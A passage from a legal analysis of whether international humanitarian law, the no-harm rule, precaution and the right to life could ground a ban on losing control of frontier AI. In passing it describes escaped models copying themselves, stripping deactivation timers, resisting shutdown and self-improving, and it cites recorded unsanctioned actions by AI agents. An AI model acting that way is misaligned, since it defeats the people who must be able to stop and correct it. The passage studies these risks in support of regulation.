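On this reading, a general-purpose model that analyses images for a network of armed drones could count as part of a weapon system, and the government using it might have to review it. Sari is unsure whether states intended this. This reading would extend the law to civilian technology, but it would be of limited use against loss of control. The reviewers would ask whether using the system in war would be lawful, and a model could pass that test and still be able to copy itself out of the laboratory. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons*, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

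Negotiators also cut wording that might have brought the controls closer to covering developers. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope has also narrowed from all international law to IHL alone. This may be the greater loss for anyone hoping to reuse the text, since most of the law that applies in peacetime is outside IHL.

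The duty to ensure respect is broader but no better suited to loss of control. The ICRC understands it as a duty of due diligence to prevent violations, including those by other states. The United States rejects that wider reading. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ relied on the duty when it found that the United States must not encourage the contras to violate the rules of war. The duty might also bar a government from letting a company sell targeting software to an army known to bomb civilians. But even on the widest reading, it covers only violations of humanitarian law, and a model's escape in peacetime is not one.

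### Elementary considerations of humanity

The best argument for applying the Martens Clause outside war starts with the ICJ's judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, when the countries were at peace. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships.

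Hague Convention VIII, the 1907 treaty on naval mines, applied only in war, so the ICJ based this duty on general principles instead, beginning with "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court used the phrase "elementary considerations of humanity" again to explain why the fundamental rules of IHL bind every state. Supporters of an extension can therefore argue that the humanity in the Martens Clause is the same principle, and that it would be perverse for people to lose its protection when the fighting ends.

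The argument has some support outside the law of war. In 2016 the International Law Commission drafted articles on protecting people in disasters, and its commentary on the role of humanity in disaster relief cited *Corfu Channel*. The facts of that case also make a good analogy for runaway AI, since nobody was controlling the mines and their owner was unknown.

The text of the Martens Clause supports opponents of applying it to loss of control. The modern version protects "civilians and combatants", and people are civilians or combatants only in relation to a war. The clause covers cases that Additional Protocol I leaves out, but the Protocol itself applies only to armed conflict. The 1899 version protected "populations", which sounds broader, but it filled gaps in a set of rules about war on land.

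There is also a substantive reason to keep the clause in the law of war. War suspends much of the ordinary ban on killing, so soldiers need a principle that limits what they may do when the detailed rules run out. In peacetime, that ban already applies. The law on AI instead lacks duties to test, contain and shut down systems, and anyone trying to derive those duties from the principle of humanity would have to write most of them from scratch.

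Supporters could point out that the clause has already influenced rules that apply in peacetime. Governments cited the public conscience in the preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids them to produce or stockpile mines at any time. This fairly answers the claim that humanity and conscience matter only in war. It does not show that the clause can govern civilian technology, because mines are weapons and governments had to write a treaty to ban them.

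*Corfu Channel* is probably more useful without the Martens Clause. The ICJ did not cite the clause in that case, and lawyers who can rely directly on considerations of humanity in peacetime do not need to extend a text about combatants. But Albania's duty was to warn of a danger it knew about. By analogy, a government that learned of an escaped model moving towards foreign power stations would find it very hard to justify keeping quiet. A duty to forbid companies from building such models would need another source, possibly the judgment's other principle, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states.

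### The off switch and the mission

The working draft of 18 December 2025 contained two measures that look much closer to an AI red line. Under the first, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner", or that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. Under the second, they should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through machine learning while it operates, without human intervention.

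The deactivation measure in the CCW draft resembles the Global Call's termination principle but is weaker. The Global Call's example would ban even the development of systems without an immediate off switch. Under the CCW draft, states "should" provide deactivation, but the word "or" lets them use a timer instead, so a drone that nobody can recall would satisfy the measure if it disabled itself after an hour.

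A deactivation timer may be good enough for a drone, because a drone is one object and its battery will run out anyway. It would not work so well for software that has copied itself, because deactivating the original leaves the copies running, and a capable system might remove the timer from them. The CCW draft has no rule on replication, so negotiators of AI red lines who borrowed this measure would need to add a requirement that operators know where every copy is, or that the system be unable to make copies without permission.

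The CCW draft's measure on mission parameters covered a weapon's targets, area of operation and time limits, but not general self-improvement. A drone could apparently retrain its own vision software in flight if its mission stayed much the same, although another part of the draft recommended new reviews when changes significantly affected targeting. The campaign's example would prohibit any system that can significantly improve itself without authorisation, whatever its mission. Both texts depend on what counts as significant, and the CCW draft seemed to let a weapon make smaller changes to its own mission.

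The text changed repeatedly after December. The UN's disarmament office lists a June version, two draft reports and the final report (UNODA, 2026). According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that the drafters now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He was probably presenting the paragraph on mission parameters at the time. "Material" seems unlikely to settle the matter, since a hundred small changes may have a large combined effect without any one being material.

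The measure was still in the text the next day, when Türkiye put its interpretation on the United Nations record hours before adoption. It said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has approved beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". That is reasonable for a drone that has to dodge a missile, but self-preservation is one of seven warning signs of loss of control in a list that Chin and colleagues cite. If negotiators copied the paragraph into an AI agreement, they would have to decide whether a system may protect itself from its own operators, a question that hardly arises with a missile.

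What happened to the deactivation measure in the final week is harder to trace. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and the chair's later presentation refers only to "relevant measures" on control. Other safeguards were removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

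Neither measure has become binding law. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the review conference weakened its mandate overnight in November. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three they had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. States may still include a requirement for an off switch in the eventual document, but any one of them can block it.

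### Human control as drafting and as law

Much of the drafting could still be useful for AI. A definition based on what a system can do, like the CCW's, would suit general-purpose models, because their makers can always name a harmless purpose. A design duty modelled on the 1907 rule could apply once control is lost, for example by requiring a system to halt within a fixed time of losing contact with its authorised operators. Both would give developers a more definite requirement than a general promise of human control.

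As law, the idea applies much less well to loss of control. In the CCW texts, people must keep control over weapons so that they can obey the rules on attacks. If there is no attack, those rules do not apply, and the requirement loses its legal basis.

The kind of control is also different. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control while another has lost it. A commander may have complete control over an autonomous weapon, which would satisfy much of what is sought under the CCW, even though the people in the weapon's path have no control over it. Campaigners for a loss-of-control red line worry about a system that no one controls, not even the company that built it.

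The EU AI Act offers a closer legal model. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons* notes, article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The rule covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and it assumes that the system will stop when someone presses the button. But it is a legal duty about civilian technology, and the EU could impose it without first establishing that an armed conflict exists.

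## The duty to prevent harm across borders

Under customary international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. Lawyers usually call this the no-harm rule. It applies in peacetime and covers the activities of private companies, so it can apply to AI laboratories. It is therefore a more promising basis than IHL for a red line on loss of control. But courts developed the rule mainly for pollution, and governments usually comply with it by regulating a dangerous activity rather than banning it.

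### From a smelter to a pulp mill

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In its final award of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the injury was serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence". The smelter was privately owned, but Canada had to make sure that the company complied. The tribunal let the smelter stay open and limited its emissions.

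The ICJ stated more broadly in *Corfu Channel* (1949), the case about mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This principle is not limited to pollution, which makes it attractive for new technologies, but it depends on what the government knew.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on the river between them. The ICJ held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that might cause such damage across a border. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle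 the mill it had authorised.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the ICJ applied the rule to climate change, in an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested. It was only the court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law. The unanimity will make it hard for governments to dispute the court's reading of the law.

Some governments had argued that the no-harm rule covers only direct damage by one country to another, as at Trail. According to the text published by the United Nations, the judges disagreed. A risk can come from the combined activities of many states and companies, even if nobody can work out each state's share. This could matter for AI if several companies in several countries push each other to take risks that none would take alone.

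This duty of due diligence requires a state to pass suitable laws, enforce them against public and private operators, and seek the scientific information it needs. The judges expect more from states with more money and expertise. They also consider current international standards, including non-binding ones. Declarations such as the leaders' call for control of frontier AI could therefore gradually raise the level of care that states owe.

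The judges called the required standard for climate change "stringent" because the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had established the risk beyond dispute. No comparable scientific consensus exists on loss of control of AI, so lawyers cannot simply assume that the same standard applies. But the judges also said that a state must take more care as the possible harm becomes more serious or more probable. A government facing a small risk of a permanent catastrophe might therefore owe a high level of care even while scientists disagree about the odds.

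A state can also break the duty before anyone is harmed. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, damage must be proved to obtain compensation but not to establish a breach. This is essential for loss of control over AI, because the worst cases might leave nobody to bring a claim.

A government may breach the duty through its own decisions about private business. Granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or subsidising production may itself be a wrongful act of the state, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's summary. By analogy, a government that paid for an AI developer's data centres and imposed no safety conditions might be responsible for that choice, even though the developer's conduct is not attributable to it. A government also could not avoid the customary rule by staying out of treaties, since the judges held that the climate treaties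 do not displace customary law.

### What the 2001 articles require

The most detailed statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary. The General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but states have not turned them into a treaty, so they are not binding by themselves. Lawyers use them as evidence of customary international law, and the ICJ relied on the commentary in 2025 when it explained why richer states must do more.

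The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, that take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and that risk causing significant harm abroad through their "physical consequences". The harm can be to people, property or the environment. It is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The International Law Commission decided against listing dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date. AI development is therefore not excluded just because nobody had frontier models in mind in 2001.

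If the articles covered a frontier training run, the home state's duties might look like this.

| Article | Duty of the home state | Possible application to a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm, or at least minimise the risk | Rules on testing, security and containment, with inspectors to enforce them |
| 6 | Require authorisation for the activity and for any major change to it | A permit before training starts, and another before the model gets access to the open internet |
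| 7 | Base the decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad | Tests of whether the model can copy itself or resist shutdown, with a public authority evaluating the results |
| 8 | Notify the states likely to suffer harm, then wait up to six months for their response | Notice to most of the world, because a model could spread to any connected country |
| 9 and 10 | Consult those states and look for an equitable balance of interests | Talks about safeguards, in which the benefits of the model also count |

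Article 6 also covers activities already under way when the state accepted the duty, so a government would have to review models that companies were already running. If the government has not notified other states, article 11 lets a state with reasonable grounds for concern ask it to do so.

Some of these rules would work badly for AI. Six months is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks or months, and consulting nearly every government about each training run would be impractical. A general procedure for a class of models might work better, and the ICJ accepted something similar for greenhouse gases. Article 14 also lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. Governments and companies would probably claim that most of the important information about a frontier model falls into one of those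 categories.

A home state cannot excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power over the company. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, after private British shipyards supplied warships to the Confederacy. It said that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that a state must amend its laws if they are insufficient. In 1986, after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately. The International Law Commission cites both cases to explain what due diligence means.

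### Likely harm and unlikely disaster

The 2001 articles cover risks that carry a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. They exclude a very low probability of merely significant harm. The International Law Commission judges risk by the combined effect of an accident's probability and magnitude. It gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them.

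Suppose that a government must decide whether to authorise a training run. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Possible outcome | Probability | Harm abroad | Probability × harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks out of a test and damages foreign companies' servers | 1 in 5 | $50 million | $10 million | Yes |
| A rare fault does the same damage | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 | Probably not |
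| The developer permanently loses control of the model, and people abroad die | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million deaths | 100 deaths | Yes |

The rare fault and the permanent loss of control are equally unlikely, but only the loss of control would be disastrous, so the government would have to act to prevent it. Suppose better containment costs $200 million and reduces the probability of losing control permanently to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths falls from 100 to 10, at a cost of about $2.2 million for each death avoided. A government exercising due diligence would find it hard to argue that this is too expensive.

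The risk from one training run also understates the total risk. If companies did 300 such runs over ten years, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 percent. The climate opinion requires states to assess cumulative effects of this kind, so a government could not approve each run on the grounds that it adds little risk.

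Nobody knows the actual probability. If informed estimates ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the expected deaths from a single run would range from 1 to 10,000. The definition does not settle which estimate is right, and the articles do not set a minimum probability for disastrous harm. A government that preferred the lowest estimate could therefore say that the danger was too speculative to count, while another could use the highest to demand that the run be cancelled.

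### Physical consequences and computer networks

The requirement of physical consequences seems to make the duty hard to apply to software. The International Law Commission included it to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy, such as the effect of one country's interest rates on another country. The harm must follow from the nature of the activity through the laws of nature, without an intervening policy decision.

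If an escaped model shut down a foreign electricity grid and people froze, the consequences would surely be physical. It is less clear whether deleting bank records would count, and manipulating voters would probably fall outside the articles. Many of the outcomes that people fear most would therefore meet the requirement, but not every loss of control would.

In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, storing the weapons does not make their use in war inevitable, because that takes a separate decision. But explosives can also go off by accident, so the storage itself can be dangerous. Loss of control of an AI model resembles the accidental explosion. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power station seems closer to the person who decides to fire the weapons, although the Commission was thinking of governments. The articles may therefore suit loss of control better than misuse,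 which is the reverse of the usual position in AI law.

An AI model's behaviour is legally closer to a property of the activity than to a decision, because international law does not recognise a model as a decision-maker. This applies even though an AI agent, unlike an explosive, appears to choose its actions. The company that trains the model is the party that took the risk.

An AI rule could also rest on custom without the articles. Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, treats the no-harm rule as a general duty to protect the legal rights and interests of other states, and *Corfu Channel* contains no test of physical consequences. Coco and Dias (2023) discuss due diligence duties in the use of AI in *Handle with Care*, part of a handbook on warfare. However, governments disagree about whether a binding duty exists for cyber operations. France and the Netherlands accept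 one, while Britain and Israel have doubted that there is enough state practice to support it. An AI rule based on custom alone would face the same dispute.

Harm that spreads through networks is easier to classify as transboundary. The articles cover damage in any other state, whether or not the states share a border, so damage to a server in Brazil would count even if the program that caused it came from California. Identifying the state of origin may be harder. A company based in one country could train a model in a second and run it on rented machines in a third. The Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place, but if several states have jurisdiction, each must comply.

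Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. This problem is serious once copies have spread, although a government that learned of copies on its territory would then have a duty under *Corfu Channel*. The problem is smaller before training. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that governments can count, track and restrict these. A duty of prevention therefore applies before training, when the responsible state is easiest to identify.

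If a disaster stayed entirely inside the developer's own country, the no-harm rule would not apply. People there would have to rely on national law and human rights duties.

### Whether governments can foresee the danger

A state is not responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The International Law Commission judges foreseeability by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a company's confidence in its own model is not a defence. States must also keep looking for activities that have become dangerous, including those that scientists once thought safe.

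Governments have had general notice of the risk of loss of control for some time. Baker cites the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024) on dangerous malfunctions, and adds that some researchers feared developers might lose control of the most advanced systems. The 2026 edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, again included loss of control among the risks of malfunction. It judged that the systems available early that year lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, which was a good reason to monitor the technology closely.

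Governments have also spoken of the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. China's representative at that year's AI Safety Summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". Such speeches make it hard for either government to say later that it had never considered the danger, though they do not show that a disaster is likely.

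The company that builds a model usually knows more about it than any government does. But due diligence includes a duty to obtain information, so a home government that never asked for a developer's internal test records would struggle to defend its ignorance. That duty would have to begin before the company releases the model, because the model could escape during testing.

The Commission says that the degree of harm should also be foreseeable. Now that the UK AI Security Institute has recorded unsanctioned actions by AI agents, governments can hardly call *significant* harm abroad unforeseeable. The foreseeability of disastrous harm is more contestable, since Uuk and colleagues found the earlier experimental evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible". That evidence is enough to require investigation and serious safeguards. Whether it is enough to require more depends partly on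 how the law treats scientific uncertainty.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle addresses dangers that scientists cannot yet confirm. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Small island states had argued for the principle a year earlier, during negotiations on a climate treaty. Their spokesman said they could not wait for conclusive proof because they feared that the damage proving the danger would kill them.

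Druzin and colleagues apply this reasoning to human extinction by AI. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks of unclear probability, and threats whose existence is disputed. They put AI extinction in the last category and argue that precaution was made for such cases. They see no reason to exclude AI, since states have already extended precaution from the environment to public health and food safety. They conclude that governments have a duty to regulate the threat, and they also connect this duty to the right to life.

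Much of their evidence about AI is now dated, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Their starting point, that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", is also weak, because almost every activity has some chance of disaster. A legal duty needs a better reason for treating AI differently, and the cases that the UK AI Security Institute recorded are a better reason than the 2022 survey.

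Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle is part of customary international law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as custom. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards treating it as custom. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in environmental law whom Druzin and colleagues cite, accepted a duty to act on uncertain environmental threats but argued that general international law confined the principle to the environment. If Trouwborst is right, the principle would not cover an AI system that attacked hospitals or banks.

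Interpretations of what precaution requires also differ. On a modest reading, it lets a government regulate without waiting for proof, which is useful if another state complains that the rules restrict trade. On a stronger reading, the government must regulate. The most demanding version reverses the burden of proof, so a developer must show that a system is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues favour this version for AI because developers hold most of the information, but they acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to adopt it in *Pulp Mills*.

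The climate opinion makes part of this dispute less important. The ICJ treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, and avoided deciding whether it is a separate customary rule. It agreed that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". In a resolution that August, the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, similarly extended due diligence to activities that "may entail" a risk. Both texts concern the environment, so a court would still have to apply the approach to AI, but extending an accepted standard of care is easier than creating a new principle.

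Critics object to precaution itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it can be paralysing, because regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks. A halt to AI research might delay medical discoveries, for example. John McGinnis, another legal scholar, called his chapter on the subject "The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat". In 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that a Californian safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

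Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule that forbids anything with an uncertain danger, but much weaker against a requirement to test a model, secure it and report the results, which sacrifices little if the danger turns out not to exist. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures. The more a measure sacrifices, the better the evidence for it has to be, and a complete ban sacrifices more than any other measure.

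### Regulating an activity or stopping it

Unlike a red line, the no-harm rule normally takes an activity's benefits into account. Under article 10 of the 2001 articles, states weigh the danger of an activity against its social, economic and technical advantages. The International Law Commission adds that precautions should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. If consultations fail, the home state may still go ahead, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. A state's breach of its duty of prevention does not in itself make the activity unlawful. These provisions could leave considerable discretion to an AI company's home government, which may expect growth and military advantage from the technology.

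Campaigners can reply that most dangerous industries can operate safely enough. The smelter at Trail could reduce its fumes, but perhaps nobody knows how to contain a sufficiently capable AI system. If a training run has a real chance of ending in disaster and no available precaution reduces that chance to a tolerable level, refusing permission may be the only appropriate measure left. The articles allow for refusal because they require the home state to authorise the activity in advance, and the Commission assumes that the state will stop an existing activity if it denies authorisation.

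This is a good argument, although the articles never say when a state *must* refuse. The case law gives it limited support. In 1973 the ICJ ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid nuclear tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australia. France kept testing that summer, then announced that it would end its atmospheric tests, and the judges closed the case without deciding whether the tests were lawful. In 2001 Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop Britain from starting up a plant that made nuclear fuel beside the Irish Sea. The tribunal declined and told the two governments to exchange information and cooperate. A court that declined to halt a nuclear plant on the evidence it had would probably hesitate to halt an AI laboratory.

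Scientists have been more willing than judges to stop work that they could not contain. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they deferred certain high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment. Chesterman, who proposes a red line against "uncontainable" AI, notes that many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or funding conditions. He also says Asilomar would be difficult to repeat because AI developers are more numerous and compete with one another, whereas nearly all the biologists worked at public institutions and most of the world's leading researchers could meet in one place.

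The Asilomar rule was conditional, and a red line based on due diligence would be too. A government would have to refuse permission until someone could show adequate containment, and could then grant it. The legal argument therefore fits the September 2026 request to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" better than a permanent prohibition. A conditional ban could be as strict as an absolute one until the condition was met, and it would give developers a reason to work on meeting it.

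Letting companies proceed and making them pay for the damage, as opponents of any ban might prefer, could work for damaged servers but offers little after a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible or kills the people owed compensation. The Commission preferred prevention because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines compensation schemes for nuclear energy, vaccine injuries and environmental damage as possible models for AI. It finds useful ideas in them, such as strict liability and shared compensation funds, but also structural limits on applying them to AI. It also finds that the cooperation these schemes need conflicts with the rivalry between states.

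The remaining weakness is that the home state makes the decision. Under the articles, other states can object, request consultations and seek an impartial fact-finding commission, but they have no veto. If governments wanted the power to stop one another's training runs, they would have to create it by treaty. Baker describes a weaker rule, which would require governments to notify the other parties before the training of an advanced system began, and a stronger one, which would require them to wait for approval from those parties or from an international body.

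## The right to life and the duty to prevent atrocities

Human rights law also protects people who live in the same country as an AI developer, unlike the no-harm rule, because a government owes its duties to individuals, starting with its own population. It applies in peacetime, unlike most of IHL. The most relevant right for loss of control is the right to life. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids arbitrary killing and requires states to protect life by law.

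More than 170 states have joined the Covenant, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, in which case it binds China anyway.

### What article 6 asks of a government

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, gave the fullest reading of article 6 in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. The committee's general comments do not bind states, but the ICJ has said that it gives the committee's interpretations great weight.

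The committee distinguishes between respecting life and ensuring it. Respecting life means that the state's own agents must not kill arbitrarily. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this duty covers only state agents, so it would rarely apply to a private laboratory. The duty to ensure life is much broader. A government must adopt laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies, and it can violate article 6 even if nobody dies. The standard is again due diligence, which means the measures must be reasonable and must not impose a disproportionate burden on the state.

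Most of the UN Human Rights Committee's examples are mundane. Governments must continuously supervise private hospitals and transport companies. Protocols for administering new drugs need a basis in law and effective safeguards. Where necessary, states should have disaster plans for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The committee clearly expects governments to regulate dangerous private activities before they kill anyone, though it probably did not have escaped AI models in mind.

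Two cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate European treaty, show how much the duty to protect life depends on the type of danger. In *Osman* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and killed his father. The court asked whether the British police knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person, and found no violation. In *Öneryıldız* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried the houses beside it, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The court held that Türkiye had violated the right to life, although nobody could have named the victims in advance.

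Loss of control is more like the rubbish tip, since experts have warned of a technical danger to people nobody can identify yet. But the experts in Istanbul had inspected a particular site and described a well-understood process, so a court might not treat general warnings about frontier AI as equivalent. Test results showing that a particular model had evaded its controls would be much closer to the Istanbul experts' findings.

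For a state that hosts an AI developer, article 6 therefore seems to require a law that covers dangerous training and testing, an authority able to supervise the company, and a plan for responding if an AI system escapes. Whether a burden is disproportionate should depend on the stakes. Druzin and colleagues point out that even Cass Sunstein accepts "a large margin of safety" for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

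The government must also investigate deaths that may have been unlawful, and must do so independently, promptly and transparently. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, this duty applies even when potentially lethal force created a serious risk to life but killed nobody. An AI near miss does not involve lethal force in the usual sense, so a duty to investigate one would extend the committee's rule. This would be sensible, because there may be no opportunity to investigate after the worst accidents.

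### People in other countries

If a model escaped from a company's laboratory and corrupted a foreign hospital's records, article 6 would require the hospital's country to protect the patients. The UN Human Rights Committee thinks the company's home country has a duty to them too. In its view, that country must take appropriate measures to ensure that corporate activities on its territory are consistent with the right to life if those activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on people abroad.

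A company could dispute that the impact was direct, since many events separate a decision to train a model from a patient's death. Its home government could dispute that the duty applies at all. The Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long argued that both conditions must hold, which would exclude almost everyone abroad. The committee reads "and" more broadly, to include people whose right to life a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. That reading suits a technology that spreads through networks, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, rejects it.

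### Autonomous weapons in peacetime

The UN Human Rights Committee also concludes that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" should not be developed and put into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6 and other international law.

The committee's condition goes further than the text that states agreed under the CCW in September 2026. It covers development, applies to police forces, which the ICRC also worries about, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon. But it is less strict than it looks, because the committee does not say who must establish conformity. IHL would also still decide much of the outcome in wartime, since the committee accepts that killing consistent with IHL is generally not arbitrary. A government could, for example, build an anti-missile gun, document its tests and satisfy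 the condition.

### What the Swiss climate case allows

The closest judicial precedent for a diffuse, future danger is a climate case. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of older Swiss women, and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little to limit global warming. In April 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland by 16 votes to 1, according to the court's press release, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland (ECHR 087 (2024) 09.04.2024)* (2024). International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* describes the ruling as the first by an international court against a state on human rights grounds for insufficient climate action.

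The women had invoked the right to life, but the judges based the ruling on the right to private and family life. They read into it a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on "lives, health, well-being and quality of life", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*. One judge, Tim Eicke, objected that the majority had created a new right.

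The judges examined whether Switzerland had a serious system for reducing the danger, without trying to work out which emissions had harmed which woman. They gave the government little freedom over whether to commit itself and set targets, but a lot over how to meet them. Switzerland failed even this test because it had not quantified its national emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed its earlier targets. The judges also emphasised sharing the burden between generations, so it made no difference that much of the harm lay in the future.

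A court could use the same method for AI, though it would have less to measure, because nobody has an equivalent of a carbon budget for loss of control. The judges could still ask whether a government had set any threshold at which developers must stop, and whether anyone enforced it. A government with neither a threshold nor enforcement would be in somewhat the same position as Switzerland.

The court was much stricter about who could complain. The European Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint in the public interest by someone who is not personally a victim. Individuals therefore had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. The registry's summary in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland (ECHR 087 (2024) 09.04.2024)* calls this an "especially high threshold". None of the four women met it, but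 the association could proceed on behalf of people who faced specific threats.

An individual would have difficulty bringing a complaint about human extinction, because extinction threatens everyone about equally and nobody stands out as a victim. The individual's case gets no stronger as the danger spreads to more people. An association might avoid this problem, but the judges designed the exception for associations for climate change and would have to be persuaded to extend it.

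On the same day, the court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against more than 30 governments. It declined to hold that other countries' emissions brought people in Portugal under those countries' jurisdiction. By that reasoning, a patient in Lisbon could not complain to the court that Britain had failed to regulate a laboratory in London. The UN committee takes a considerably more generous view of effects abroad.

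The remedy was also modest. The court declared a violation and let Switzerland choose its own measures, under the supervision of other European governments. International IDEA still listed the case as in progress in April 2026.

Druzin and colleagues see the existing courts and monitoring bodies as a major advantage of human rights law over other international law. They are right in general, but the advantage is smallest for the United States and China, where it would matter most. The European Court has no jurisdiction over either country, and neither lets individuals complain to the UN committee.

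### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty specifically on AI and human rights exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024), the 46-member organisation to which the European Court belongs, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States and Britain but not China. Only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified it, in May 2026.

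The convention would require governments to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they would have to require testing before a system's first use. They would also have to provide remedies for human rights violations, including a way to complain to a competent authority.

The convention would fully cover public bodies and companies acting for them. For other companies, governments only have to "address risks and impacts" and can choose how. According to the declarations on Overheid.nl, Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that negotiators lowered protection during drafting, partly by regulating private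 companies only indirectly. She does not think the general wording makes the duties weak, and expects courts to use the principles when they develop human rights standards.

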